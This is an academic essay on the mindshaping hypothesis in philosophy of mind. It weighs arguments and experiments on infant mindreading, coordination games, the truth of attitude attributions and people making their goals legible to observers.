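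Evolution could ensure this for some goals. If people inherit an expectation that others will seek food, avoid danger and protect their children, it will often be correct, because others have inherited those goals too. Huebner makes a similar point about simulation, which is that we can reasonably assume others resemble us where evolution has shaped the links between goals and the ways of pursuing them, but not in their beliefs about democracy or urban gentrification. Evolution can't have supplied a prior about bidding at auctions either. An observer has to learn about such things from the people around her, and what she learns will apply to a stranger only if the stranger resembles them. The third premise therefore looks too strong for simple goals, but much more plausible for attitudes that depend on culture.

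### How well people read each other, and what made them alike

The fourth premise, that people work out each other's attitudes quickly and accurately, may also claim too much. Andrews lists ten methods that people use to understand one another. Ascribing beliefs and desires is only one of them, and others include relying on stereotypes, personality traits, past behavior and the situation. Someone who has seen Putri drink tea every morning for a year can predict that she will drink tea tomorrow without knowing what she believes about tea. Zawidzki agrees that people ascribe propositional attitudes less often than philosophers have supposed. This fits his view that everyday coordination doesn't depend on such ascriptions, but it also leaves him with less success to explain. If people seldom ascribe attitudes, and often get them wrong when they do, a special process isn't needed to explain their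 accuracy.

There is some evidence that likeness helps people read each other's minds. For a 2026 symposium on mindshaping, Ian Apperly reported a study of 2,500 adolescents and adults that supported the predictions that people find it easier to read the minds of those who resemble them, and that better mindreaders adapt more flexibly to people who don't. But the fifth step of Zawidzki's argument is about where the likeness came from. Two farmers in a drought will both hope for rain because they have similar bodies and the same problem, and neither needed to be taught to want water. Shaping is one of several sources of likeness, and the argument doesn't show that it is always the one that matters.

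### Criticizing people instead of reinterpreting them

McGeer and Zawidzki also argue from how people react when someone acts against an attitude ascribed to them. Suppose Mia tells her friend Leo that she thinks eating meat is wrong, and a week later she orders a steak. If Leo only wanted to know her mind, he should conclude that he had misjudged her and expect her to order steak again. He is more likely to say, "I thought you were against that," and wait for her to explain herself or change her order. Peters quotes Zawidzki's conclusion that sanctioning people in this way "makes most sense" if ascriptions serve to shape minds rather than read them.

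Peters answers that it makes equally good sense if they do both. Leo may even be criticizing Mia so that he can keep reading her mind. If she learns to stand by what she says, he can use her words as evidence of what she thinks. Reading would then be the main purpose and shaping would serve it.

Leo can also criticize Mia and change his mind about her at the same time. Andrews imagines turning up late to a meeting and blaming the traffic. Her colleagues are annoyed and criticize her, but they also learn something about her journey and now expect her to allow for traffic next time, so the excuse will work only once in a while. To test the argument from sanctions, a researcher would need to know what critics predict as well as what they say. If Leo complains about the steak but would still bet on Mia ordering vegetables next week, he has kept his original interpretation. If he would bet on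 another steak, he has abandoned it, even if he still thinks she ought to live up to it.

Peters goes further and argues that ascribing an attitude normally requires some detection. When Leo judges that Mia thinks eating meat is wrong, he takes it to be true that she thinks so. People can't judge something to be true simply by deciding to. For example, nobody can come to believe that it is raining just because a friend has offered them money to believe it. So Leo needs evidence about Mia's mind and some ability to recognize it.

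A defender of mindshaping could answer that Leo is only keeping track of Mia's commitments. She said eating meat is wrong, so by their shared norms she has to stand by it or take it back, and Leo needs only to have heard her. Peters replies that if she had sounded unconvinced, Leo wouldn't have ascribed the belief to her, so he must also have been monitoring how sure she was. That seems right about belief, but people also hold one another to commitments they doubt are sincere. A mother whose son mutters that he'll tidy his room can hold him to it without believing he means to. Zawidzki could also describe a mutter or a frown as a pattern in behavior, which an observer can notice without ascribing any attitude.

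Peters thinks that wanting Mia to have the belief isn't enough for Leo to ascribe it to her, since research on motivated reasoning suggests that people whose wishes bias their conclusions still look for evidence that makes those conclusions seem reasonable. Another possibility is that Leo's ascription is about the future, and that making it causes it to become true. McGeer and Zawidzki say something like this about people's statements about themselves. A woman who announces that she wants to learn Greek, for example, can make that true by studying. But Leo can't govern Mia's actions in that way, and Peters quotes McGeer herself saying so.

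Peters makes a good case that people use evidence when they ascribe attitudes, but they may still need mindshaping to interpret that evidence. McGeer's chess player detects a real threat to her queen, but she can do so only because she and her opponent have learned the same game.

### How shaping could get started

If people can read each other only after shaping has made them alike, it isn't obvious how the shaping began. A grandmother who corrects a child's knot has to know which knot the child is trying to tie. The child has to work out which of her grandmother's movements are part of tying the knot and which are due to stiff fingers. If they need to read each other's minds to do this, mindreading came before mindshaping. In the abstract of his 2026 lecture, Zawidzki calls this bootstrapping problem the main challenge to his hypothesis.

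His earlier work suggests an answer. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra have found that infants adopt what Gergely calls the teleological stance, meaning they interpret behavior as an efficient way to reach a goal, given the obstacles. In one type of study, infants watch an animated figure jump over an obstacle to reach something, and then the experimenters remove the obstacle. Infants look longer if the figure still jumps than if it goes straight to its goal, and psychologists usually treat longer looking as a sign of surprise. Infants expect boxes and abstract shapes, as well as people, to act efficiently. But if a human hand opens an empty, transparent box before picking up an object in front of it, infants don't treat picking up the object as the hand's goal, because opening the box was pointless.

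This ability could guide imitation even in a child who has no concept of belief. In a study by Gergely and colleagues, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light panel by pressing it with her forehead. The infants copied the forehead press when her hands had been free, but used their own hands when hers had been occupied with a blanket. They seem to have treated the odd method as the point of the demonstration only when the adult could easily have used her hands. A child who can do this has a way to tell which parts of an action to copy, and the copying will gradually make her more like the adults around her.

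Infants may do more than this. When researchers gave 15-month-olds a wordless version of the Sally-Anne story, they looked longer if Sally went straight to the new hiding place than if she went back to the old one, as though they knew she had a false belief. iCog's *A philosophical perspective on the infant mindreading puzzle* divides explanations of such results into rich accounts, on which infants represent beliefs by about their first birthday, and lean accounts, which deny this. If a rich account is correct, shaping can start with children who already read minds, but the primacy thesis faces a serious problem, because children can read beliefs before their upbringing has had long to make them like other people.

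Zawidzki defends a lean account in which infants add only one thing to the teleological stance: they use signs such as gaze direction to keep track of the information someone has. He supports this by reinterpreting an experiment in which Rose Scott and Renée Baillargeon showed 18-month-olds two toy penguins, one solid and the other in two pieces. First, an adult put a key in the bottom half of the two-piece penguin and fitted the halves together, so that it looked just like the solid one. Later, while she was away, a gloved hand assembled the two-piece penguin, put it under a transparent cover, and put the solid penguin under an opaque one. The adult came back with her key. The infants looked longer when she reached for the transparent cover, so they apparently expected her to try the opaque one.

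Scott and Baillargeon concluded that the infants thought the adult had mistaken the visible penguin for the solid one. Zawidzki objects that she had assembled the two-piece penguin herself, so she knew it could look solid and had good reason to be unsure which one she was seeing. The infants had watched her assemble it, yet they seem to have ignored this. He concludes that they were tracking only what she had just seen, not a lasting set of beliefs. But infants who did understand belief might have assumed that she would expect to find the two-piece penguin in pieces, because it had been in pieces whenever she started work on it.

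Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly take a middle position in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (2013). They describe a simple system that can pass many false-belief tasks without representing propositional attitudes. In place of belief it uses "registration," a relation between a person, an object and a place. Registration ignores how the person thinks of the object. If Charly and Samantha are the same woman, anyone who registers Charly as being in Baltimore also registers Samantha as being there, even if they don't know that the two are one person. An infant with only this system could follow where Sally thinks her marble is but couldn't understand that Sally might mistake Charly and Samantha for two people.

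Zawidzki (2013), in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?"*, welcomes the system but doubts that it is a theory of mind. An infant who thinks a woman wants a toy on a high shelf relates her to a situation that doesn't exist yet, in which she has the toy. Butterfill and Apperly don't think that this requires the infant to attribute a hidden inner state. Zawidzki asks why attributing a false registration should require it either, since a false registration could also be a relation to a situation that doesn't exist. He suggests calling the ability a theory of rational action. If he is right, infants can begin to learn from adults, and adults to train them, before anyone does the kind of mindreading that he says depends on shaping.

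But another point in his commentary counts against this answer. Butterfill and Apperly distinguish tracking something from representing it. An animal that avoids toxic food by its smell tracks toxicity, but it may represent only the smell. Zawidzki notes that on the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, the animal does represent toxicity, because toxicity explains why evolution gave it its reaction to the smell. The same reasoning could apply to infants. If evolution made them follow people's gaze because gaze reveals what people perceive, then on Millikan's theory they represent perception, and a simple kind of mindreading comes before shaping.

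Andrews thinks that people can begin enforcing norms without language or any thought about attitudes. A nursing infant comes to expect milk when she nuzzles the breast, and according to Andrews she feels that her mother should respond, although she has no concept of a rule. An older child who is refused something she usually gets is angry with the adult, not just disappointed. If so, people can hold one another to expectations well before they can say what anyone believes. But it is hard to be sure that a baby's protest is about how her mother ought to act, since a baby who simply wanted milk would also cry.

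Whether imitation and teaching can work without any theory of mind is partly an empirical question. At the same 2026 symposium as Apperly, Ildikó Király, who studies how children learn from others, asked whether children's early tools for learning, including imitation, teaching and understanding fictional characters, can produce subtle cooperation by themselves, or whether they need at least a simple theory of mind to be useful and flexible. The light-panel study suggests that flexible imitation required infants to recognize the adult's goal and notice whether her hands were busy, though not necessarily to know what she believed. Infants who copied every movement would have pressed the panel with their foreheads in both conditions.

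Huebner avoids the problem by letting reading and shaping develop in turns, so that neither has to appear fully formed before the other. In his sequence, our ancestors first had the intentional stance and simple ways of shaping behavior through reward and punishment. These created conditions in which a minimal ability to read minds could evolve, and this ability made language possible. Language let people represent more complicated goals and values and use them to shape one another in more sophisticated ways. The ability to ascribe full propositional attitudes came last, after sophisticated shaping, as Zawidzki claims, but simpler mindreading had helped produce that shaping. Huebner admits that it would take a lot to establish this sequence.

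### Primacy or mutual dependence

Peters rejects the primacy thesis, arguing that shaping also requires mindreading. Suppose Jane wants her son Tom to be a gifted pianist and keeps telling him that he is. If Tom can tell that she is only hoping, he will expect her to be less disappointed if he turns out to be ordinary, and her words will affect him less. They will affect him more if she sincerely believes them and he can tell that she does. Jane therefore has to form a belief about Tom, and Tom has to recognize that she holds it. Peters also cites an experiment in which telling children that they were tidy reduced littering more than telling them that they ought to be tidy.

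This argument is about how well shaping works, and it leaves open whether shaping or mindreading evolved first. Without any mindreading, Jane might still shape Tom, though less effectively. The argument also doesn't cover all kinds of shaping, since Peters limits his discussion to cases in which people ascribe attitudes to each other. A defender of the primacy thesis could accept everything he says about Jane and Tom and still insist that imitation and simple norms made human minds alike long before parents formed opinions about their children's talents.

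The defender can't easily show that shaping came before every kind of detection. The best answer to the bootstrapping problem assumes that infants can recognize goals from the beginning, and recognizing that someone is trying to reach a toy is already a way of detecting what that person wants. Zawidzki can deny that this is full mindreading, because it doesn't require understanding belief. But many of the goals that observers agree on are this simple, and for them the argument from intractability gives little reason to think that shaping has to come first.

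The case for shaping is stronger when a goal makes sense only against a background of beliefs and customs, as when a bidder raises her hand to drive up the price for a rival. To recognize her goal, an observer needs to know how auctions work and what bidders usually want, and both depend on what people have taught one another. But teaching also requires people to detect motives. An experienced dealer has to notice that a beginner is bidding out of pride before warning him against it, and the dealer can notice this quickly because he has spent years among people who learned to bid as he did.

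## How agreement can arise without discovery

Two people can agree about what someone wants without either having discovered it. Suppose two tutors at a medical school both think that a first-year student wants to be a surgeon. They may have detected a goal she had anyway, by noticing that she stays late to watch operations. They may say the same of every student because that is the convention at their school. Or she may have arrived wanting to be a family doctor and come to want surgery because everyone around her expected it, in which case shaping has made their answer true. A researcher who records only what the tutors say can't tell which of these happened.

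### Agreement, accuracy and timing

Suppose the school admits 100 students, of whom 50 want to be surgeons and 50 want to be family doctors. Two careful tutors judge each student from independent evidence, and each tutor is right 90 percent of the time. They are both right on 81 percent of the students (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1). Because there are only two possible answers, two wrong answers always match, so the tutors agree on 82 percent of the students.

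Two tutors who say "surgeon" for every student, without looking at any of them, agree about everyone but are right about only half.

Now suppose the students pick up on what the careless tutors expect, and 80 percent of the would-be family doctors, or 40 students, come to want surgery instead. By the final year, 90 students want to be surgeons. The careless tutors still say "surgeon" every time and still agree about everyone, but they are now right about 90 percent of the students.

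| How the tutors judge | They agree about | Right about first-year goals | Right about final-year goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| From independent evidence, and no student changes | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| Always "surgeon", and no student changes | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "surgeon", and 40 students change | 100% | 50% | 90% |

The careless tutors agree with each other more than the careful ones do, so agreement is a poor sign of detection. Accuracy in the final year is also a poor sign, because both groups can score 90 percent. Combining the two measures doesn't solve the problem. If the careful tutors had worked from the same notes and made the same mistakes, they would have agreed about every student and been right about 90 percent of them, just like the careless tutors whose students changed. The two groups can be told apart only by their accuracy about the goals students had on arrival, before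 the students knew what anyone expected of them. The careful tutors are right about 90 percent of those goals, and the careless ones about half.

A researcher could also look at the tutors' mistakes. By the final year, the careless tutors are wrong about all ten students who still want to be family doctors, whereas a careful tutor would be right about nine of them on average. But these mistakes show only how a tutor judges, not where the students' goals came from, since a careful observer can also detect a goal that shaping produced, like Ron's wish to make cabinets. To find out about the shaping, the researcher needs the early measurement and also a comparison group that never learned of the expectation, because students change their minds for many other reasons. Experiments on expectancy effects face the same problem.

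### Schelling's focal points

The careless tutors agree because they follow a custom. People can also agree without a custom or a chance to talk, as the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his best-known example, which Pérez-Zapata and Apperly retell in *Mindshaping, Coordination, and Intuitive Alignment*, two strangers have to meet in New York but can't arrange a time or place. Any spot will do as long as they both choose it, and Schelling's solution is Grand Central Station at noon. Such an answer is a focal point, the option people pick when each tries to choose what the others will choose. Economists call this kind of problem a pure coordination game, in which the players win if they give the same answer and don't care which answer it is.

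Mindreading leads to circular reasoning here, even though it looks like the obvious way to win. One stranger tries to work out where the other will go, and realizes that his choice depends on where he expects her to go. However long she continues, she never reaches a place that he would choose for reasons that don't depend on her.

Calling Grand Central salient doesn't help much. The philosopher David Lewis defined salience as standing out by being unique in some conspicuous respect, but as *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* explains, standing out doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to choose an option. The stranger has a reason to go to the station only if she expects the other to go there too, and that expectation is what needed explaining.

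Some theorists suggest that the players ask what they should do as a team, or what they would agree on if they could bargain. Pérez-Zapata and Apperly think people may well reason like this, but that it can't explain why both players think of the same station. They suggest instead that years of conversation leave the members of a group with similar intuitions about what is obvious, much as people talking to each other gradually converge on the same words, grammar and pronunciation.

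A focal point can differ from the first thing that comes to mind. When Mehta, Starmer and Sugden asked students in 1994 to name any positive number, the most common answer was 7, and 1 came fourth. When they asked students to name the same number as a partner, 40 percent said 1. But they found such a shift on only 4 of their 20 problems. Pérez-Zapata and Apperly point out that students at one university are so alike that their first thoughts may match even when they aren't trying to coordinate. People from different countries make a better test.

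### Naming a city

Pérez-Zapata and Apperly summarize nine studies with 1,148 people, including British, South African and Chilean adults and children as young as four. Pérez-Zapata, Isoni and colleagues (2026), in *Three International Studies on Pure Coordination Games*, report one in which 100 Chileans and 100 South Africans named a city that they thought a partner would also name. When the partner came from their own country, 94 percent of the Chileans said Santiago, and most of the South Africans said Cape Town (42 percent) or Johannesburg (37 percent). When the partner could come from anywhere, more than half of each group said New York, which nobody had named for a partner from their own country.

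Pérez-Zapata and Apperly found completely new answers on 14 of the 15 questions, but the most common answer was not always new. Asked to name a flower when their partner was a compatriot, about half of each group named their national flower, but 31 percent of the Chileans and 27 percent of the South Africans already said "rose". When the partner could be from anywhere, more than half of each group said "rose". On questions like this, people may have just dropped the local answer and given their next choice.

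*Communication and action predictability* sums up Schelling's strategy as doing what others can predict. A Chilean who answers "New York" does this by giving up the answer that would come naturally at home for one that a stranger can expect. Zawidzki, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, says people regulate themselves in much the same way in daily life.

In another study, British and South African participants knew which country their partner came from. When paired with a South African, 80 percent of the British participants still said London, and only 4 percent said Cape Town. The South Africans adapted their answers more. 90 percent of them named their own national broadcaster when paired with a compatriot, but 67 percent named the BBC when paired with a British partner. They could do this only because they knew something true about Britain. This kind of coordination is therefore not entirely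 an alternative to detection, since a player may have to detect the other group's conventions.

Some indirect evidence supports the idea that shared history produces the matching intuitions. Pérez-Zapata, McKenzie-Smart and colleagues (2025), in *Meeting and missing minds*, found that children and adults both matched others of their own age more often than chance, but favored different answers. Asked what one would find in a garden, for example, six- and seven-year-olds most often chose a bird, and adults chose a tree. Children and adults have had different conversations, but they also differ in what they know and how well they can reason about a partner. Pérez-Zapata and Apperly also predict that people with more varied social experience will be better at matching members of other groups. In the British and South African study, people who scored higher on a scale of cultural competence matched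 better, but *Three International Studies on Pure Coordination Games* reports that the study with Chileans didn't reproduce this.

Naming a city is also very different from attributing a goal, because a player who says Santiago can be wrong only about what her partner will say, while a tutor who says that a student wants to be a surgeon can be wrong about the student even if every other tutor agrees. *The cognitive basis of alignment of intuitions* (Perez Zapata, 2023) comes closest to linking the two. It suggests that skill at matching others on social questions may help explain performance on mindreading tests, beyond the effects of verbal ability and social background. That would connect the two skills without showing that either depends on the other.

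Players in these games also have no reason to prefer one match to another, and most of the evidence for focal points comes from games like that. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) study what Schelling called tacit bargaining, which includes games where both players want to match but prefer different answers. Interpreting people is often more like these bargaining games. Two colleagues may want to agree on why their boss resigned, but each will prefer the explanation that reflects better on himself.

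The games leave out the shaping of preferences. A Chilean who answers "New York" in one of them hasn't come to like it better than Santiago. *Mindshaping and strategic learning* (2025) points out that standard game theory fixes the players' preferences before the game begins, whereas mindshaping is largely about people changing one another's preferences. It proposes a branch of game theory in which preferences can change and players can influence each other, partly so that researchers can design experiments to measure the effect.

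### Mindreading as a way of coordinating

Apperly and colleagues apply the idea of coordination to mindreading itself. On their account, a skilled mindreader picks out mental states that other people, including the person she is interpreting, would find plausible and appropriate. They call this coordination "asynchronous" because she can do it alone, using what she has learned from past conversations and anticipating how others would judge her answer.

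They compare it to choosing a present. Tulip, the head of a department, is turning fifty, and her secretary Bruno has to buy her something from the staff. He is confident that she would like a wine-tasting class best. But some of her colleagues don't drink, and it might be awkward to draw attention to her fondness for alcohol, so he buys opera tickets. Bruno has considered both Tulip's tastes and what everyone else will think of the gift.

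The account divides mindreading into three steps. First, the mindreader uses firm rules to exclude whole topics, so that a reader of *Anna Karenina* never wonders what Anna thinks of smartphones. Then a few candidate answers come to mind, depending on what the mindreader's past dealings with people have made salient. Finally, the mindreader selects the one that seems most reasonable in the circumstances. Roughly, a good answer is the one a group of people would reach given enough time to talk it over.

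This helps explain why people who understand beliefs and desires can still be bad at interpreting others. In a silent film that researchers use to test children, a man called Harold is sitting in the back of a laundry van when the driver, who hasn't noticed him, locks the door and drives off. Some children between 8 and 13 said that the driver wanted to kidnap Harold. In *Mindreading is an Asynchronous Joint Activity*, an earlier version of the same paper, Apperly, Devine and Butterfill point out that many three-year-olds already understand that people can fail to know things, so the older children probably had the concept they needed but couldn't tell which explanation was most plausible.

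Other evidence comes from experiments in which more than one answer is acceptable. Yeung showed adults a picture of a man with his daughter and asked which of four descriptions fitted him best, with 20 people in each condition. Without any background, 60 percent of younger adults said he was concentrating on what she was saying, and 20 percent said he was worried about some news he had to give her. When told that he had invited her out to tell her he was divorcing her mother, 80 percent chose the worry. Adults in their fifties leaned toward saying he was angry and annoyed with her. The experiment supports the claim that groups have their own favorite interpretations. But nobody could check what the man was feeling, so the experiment can't show whether people become better judges by favoring the same interpretation as others.

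### Too few observations, and people who aren't rational

Apperly and colleagues start from the work of the philosopher Donald Davidson to show that mindreaders need this kind of coordination. They choose him because he holds that there are facts about what people believe and want, and because he worked out in detail how an interpreter could in principle discover them.

Davidson took his inspiration from decision theory, which requires a person's preferences and expectations to fit together in a certain way. He applied the same idea to minds in general. For example, a person's beliefs have to be consistent with each other, and she and her interpreter have to agree about which observations support which conclusions. An interpreter who assumes this structure can work back from what someone says and does to what she thinks. Davidson was describing what would make it possible to read minds this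 way, and never claimed that people actually do.

Davidson's method could require an infinite number of observations. If Maxi believes that his chocolate is in the blue cupboard except on Thursdays, for example, nothing he does before Thursday will show it. Real interpreters see a few actions at most and have to fill in the rest with background assumptions. According to Apperly and colleagues, neither logic nor the evidence determines which assumptions to use. Two groups could reasonably make different ones, but people are more likely to agree if their assumptions are roughly the same.

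They also consider whether general truths about minds could fill the gap. One candidate is that people know what others have told them, but an interpreter needs further assumptions to decide whether this applies. For example, if Maxi's mother tells him that she has moved his chocolate, he may not hear her, or he may think she is joking.

The other difficulty is that real people aren't perfectly rational. Davidson's requirements describe what it is to have a mind, so on a strict reading anyone who broke them would have no beliefs or desires at all. He suggested dividing an irrational mind into rational parts, but an interpreter still has to decide where to divide it. Suppose Maxi chooses chocolate over toffee, toffee over nuts, and nuts over chocolate. If the interpreter treats one of these choices as a mistake, the other two are consistent, but his favorite could be chocolate, toffee, or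 nuts, depending on which choice she ignores. She can't work out which one to ignore from rationality alone. Apperly and colleagues conclude that she has to decide on practical grounds, including what people in her culture would say.

Apperly and colleagues make the same criticism of formal models of mindreading. In 2017, Baker and colleagues extended their inverse planning model to infer beliefs and perceptions as well as desires, and its judgments came close to people's. But Apperly and colleagues object that such models have succeeded only in simple scenarios with a very restricted set of possible beliefs and desires. They quote Stuhlmüller and Goodman, who study these models themselves and doubt that exact inference will work with a realistic number of possibilities. This is a good objection to the models as complete accounts of mindreading because, as in the maze experiments, someone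 has to supply the list of candidates. People may still weigh the candidates as the models do, and Apperly and colleagues suggest that a formal process might handle the final selection.

The arguments from Davidson establish that interpreters need assumptions that go beyond their evidence, but it is less clear that those assumptions have to come from agreement with others. An interpreter could also learn which assumptions work. Most people look for things where they left them, so she will predict well by assuming that they do, whether or not anyone agrees with her. She also seldom needs to know exactly what someone believes. To predict which cupboard Maxi will open on Monday, she doesn't have to rule out the odd belief about Thursdays.

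### When everyone is wrong

An obvious objection to the account is that a whole community can agree about someone and be mistaken. For example, a new accountant volunteers for extra work and asks a lot of questions about how the company runs. Her twenty colleagues talk it over and all conclude that she wants the manager's job. Their explanation is plausible and appropriate, but it is false, because she is planning to start her own firm and wants to learn the business first.

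Apperly and colleagues can reply that the group should include the accountant, who could correct the others. But she has good reason to keep quiet, and they might not believe her if she spoke up. Apperly and colleagues also accept that a group's agreement can be "invalid for the target", especially if the target comes from a different background. That is hard to make sense of unless whether the group is right depends on something other than its agreement. A better-informed group might correct the first one, but it would have to know more about the accountant.

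The earlier version of the paper was more exposed to this objection. In it, Apperly, Devine and Butterfill wrote that better mindreading isn't a matter of accuracy because "objective criteria for accuracy are not in play". The published version says only that the objective criteria available to mindreaders aren't enough to settle which mental states someone has. The earlier version also described different ways of making sense of an irrational person as equally accurate, while the published one says that they fit the evidence equally well. This matters because two accounts of a burglary can fit the evidence equally well even when only one is true.

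The published paper adds that it is about how people perform as mindreaders, "not metaphysics". This answers the objection, but it means the account can explain only why the twenty colleagues agree and why they regard one another as good judges of character, not whether they are right about the accountant. Even the story about the birthday present depends on this distinction. Bruno's choice of the opera is appropriate, but he believes Tulip would have liked the wine tasting more, and he could be right or wrong about that whatever the office thinks.

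Apperly and colleagues also doubt that there is a reliable standard of accuracy to use instead. Researchers can ask people what they were thinking, but people may work out their own thoughts by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret others. Researchers on "empathic accuracy" have compared observers' guesses with such reports for decades, and found only limited evidence that some observers are consistently better than others. Accuracy often depended more on how openly the person expressed her feelings and how well the observer knew her. Still, an imperfect check is better than none, and people's later actions provide another. If the accountant signs a lease on an office of her own and then resigns, her actions are evidence of her goal, regardless of what her colleagues found plausible. Apperly and colleagues have also used self-reports themselves. In one recent study, they let the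 people who had written stories about themselves decide which answers were correct.

### What makes an attribution true

Philosophers disagree about what the accountant's colleagues got wrong. For a realist, beliefs and desires are states inside a person that cause behavior, and an attribution is true if the person has that state. The accountant never wanted to be manager, so on this view her colleagues were wrong from the start, even if nothing she did that month could have shown them their mistake.

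As Apperly and colleagues explain Dennett's view, an attribution is accurate if it predicts what the person does. Successful interpretation therefore determines the facts about her mind, and Dennett doesn't require any particular state in her head. On this view, her colleagues were wrong because they would have expected her to apply for the manager's job when it came up.

Davidson thought there are facts about people's minds, just as there are facts about weight, but that facts about a person's mind depend on how all of their attitudes fit together. A desire to be manager fits badly with the lease, the resignation and what the accountant tells her husband. Davidson allowed that interpretation is somewhat indeterminate, but compared this to the choice between measuring weight in grams and in ounces. Two interpreters can describe the same mind in different terms, but that doesn't make it true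 that the accountant wants to stay.

On all three views, twenty people can agree and be wrong. Someone could also hold that the ultimate standard of correctness is social. Apperly and colleagues mention that their account could accommodate this view, but they don't argue for it. Anyone who holds it has to explain what the accountant's colleagues were wrong about, and saying that another group would have disagreed with them would not be enough.

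Shaping also raises the question of when an attribution has to be true. Suppose a medical student arrives wanting to be a family doctor, her tutors say she wants to be a surgeon, and by her final year she does. A realist will say that the tutors were wrong in the first year and right in the last. Davidson would presumably agree, since what the student said and did in her first year fitted a different goal. For Dennett, the answer depends on how far ahead the prediction reaches. The tutors would have been bad at predicting which talks she went to in her first month, but good at predicting which job she applied for five years later. If only the job counts, they will seem to have understood her all along, although she wanted it partly because of them. Dennett can avoid this by judging a claim about her first-year goals against what she did that year.

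## Experiments on people making their own goals easy to read

Psychologists have good evidence that people reveal their goals to one another, but much less evidence that people choose or keep a goal because others can read it. A woman who walks toward a café in a wide curve, so that her friend can see where she is going, is revealing a goal she already has. If she then sees a closer café but keeps heading for the first one, because her friend has seen her set off and she doesn't want to confuse him, her wish to be understood has affected the goal itself. The standard view already allows for signaling, so only evidence about choosing or keeping goals supports the stronger thesis that people fit their minds to what others can interpret.

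### The price of being understood

People act legibly when they perform an action so that an observer can tell its goal sooner or with more confidence. This usually costs them something, such as extra steps or an awkward movement. In its simplest form, the theory is that the actor chooses the action with the highest value of

value(action) = b × P(goal | action) − cost(action)

P(goal | action) is the probability that an observer who uses Bayes' rule assigns to the actor's true goal after seeing the action. The number b is how much the actor values being understood, in the same units as the cost. If b is zero, she chooses the action with the lowest cost.

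Suppose Nadia is crossing a park to the café while her friend Omar watches from a bench. He plans to meet her, but he thinks she is equally likely to be going to the café or the library. The main path leads to both and forks only near the end. A side path branches off immediately and is slightly longer than the main path for reaching the café, but much longer for reaching the library. The percentages for what Omar expects are invented, but they follow the rule that people usually take the shorter way.

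| | Main path | Side path |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the café | 10 | 12 |
| Steps to the library | 10 | 16 |
| How often Omar expects café-goers to take it | 73% | 27% |
| How often Omar expects library-goers to take it | 95% | 5% |
| Omar's confidence in the café once she has taken it | 43% | 84% |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule. If Nadia takes the side path, Omar's confidence that she wants the café rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.05), or 84 percent. If she takes the main path, it falls to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.95), or 43 percent, and he has to wait for the fork to find out. The side path is two steps longer but leaves Omar 41 percentage points more confident than the main path would, so she should take it if b is more than about five steps (2 / 0.41). If Omar had been 95 percent sure of the café from the start, he would end up 99 percent sure after the side path and 94 percent sure after the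 main one, so the detour would be worthwhile only if b were more than about 37 steps.

Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, developed a theory of this kind for movements that both do a job and send a message. In their theory, the actor weighs how far a movement departs from the usual way of doing it against the benefit, which she estimates by simulating how well her partner will recognize what she is doing. They tested it on data from an experiment in which two people had to grasp a bottle-shaped object at the same moment, and only one of them, the leader, knew whether to reach for the top or the bottom. Leaders raised their hands higher than usual on the way to the top and kept them lower than usual on the way to the bottom.

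The model reproduced the leaders' movements closely, but it did best when the amount of signaling could change from moment to moment, and Pezzulo and colleagues don't explain what sets that amount. A model with so much freedom could fit many other patterns too. The researchers suggest that leaders stop signaling once the follower seems to have understood. In one of their earlier experiments, people who knew the shared goal stopped modifying their actions when their partner became less uncertain, as we would predict from the arithmetic about Omar.

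To make her goal clear, an actor also needs to know something about the observer's mind, namely which other goals the observer is considering. In a simulation with three targets, a hand reaching for the left one had to deviate further, and for longer, to rule out the middle target than to rule out the right one. If the actor guesses wrong about which target the observer is considering, she may stop signaling too soon.

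### Showing someone a goal

The clearest experiments compare people who only pursue a goal with people who also try to show it to somebody. For *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had 59 people move around a grid on a screen. Symbols marked three possible goals, and the researchers told each participant which one held the reward. They paid one group for reaching it. They told the other group to show its location to a partner, and promised a bonus that depended on how well the partner then did.

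For two of the goals, people could choose between equally short routes, one of which looked for part of the way like a route to a different goal. People in the showing group took the more revealing route on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials (about 61 percent), compared with 1.05 (about 35 percent) for the others. The showing group did this even though their partner would have learned the goal anyway from where they stopped.

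Ho and colleagues had predicted this with a formula in which the probability of showing a path depends on what an observer would infer from it:

P(show path | goal) ∝ P(goal | path)^α

The exponent α measures how hard the demonstrator tries to be clear. At zero she picks a path at random, and as α grows she settles on the path that best singles out the goal. Unlike the equation for Nadia, this one has no separate term for the effort a path takes, but that matters little when the routes are equally long. The model failed to predict the paths people took to the third goal, in the corner. The showing group zigzagged on an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 for the others. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been trying to signal that they were heading straight for the corner, which is hard to do on a grid without diagonal moves.

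In a second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of colored tiles to reach a goal. The researchers told them which of three colors were safe and which lost them points. People who only had to reach the goal took efficient routes. Those who had to teach a partner which colors were safe wandered over several safe colors and sometimes went back and forth between them. On average, they returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the other group.

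Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, then showed these 464 demonstrations to new observers and asked them which colors were safe. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been trying to show something. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14. Most of the benefit came from the change in the demonstrators' behavior, which helped observers even when nobody told them to expect a lesson.

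The same researchers also found that people will take risks to be understood. They asked 80 people to cross a grid with green tiles that sometimes threw the player over the next square. This happened three quarters of the time in some rounds and one quarter of the time in others. Jumping was useful for getting past a red square, but a player who landed on the red square lost 10 points. About half the players also had to show a partner whether the green tiles were strong or weak, and won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer. These players made about 0.7 more jumps per round than the others, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. Their demonstrations more than doubled the odds that an observer would answer correctly.

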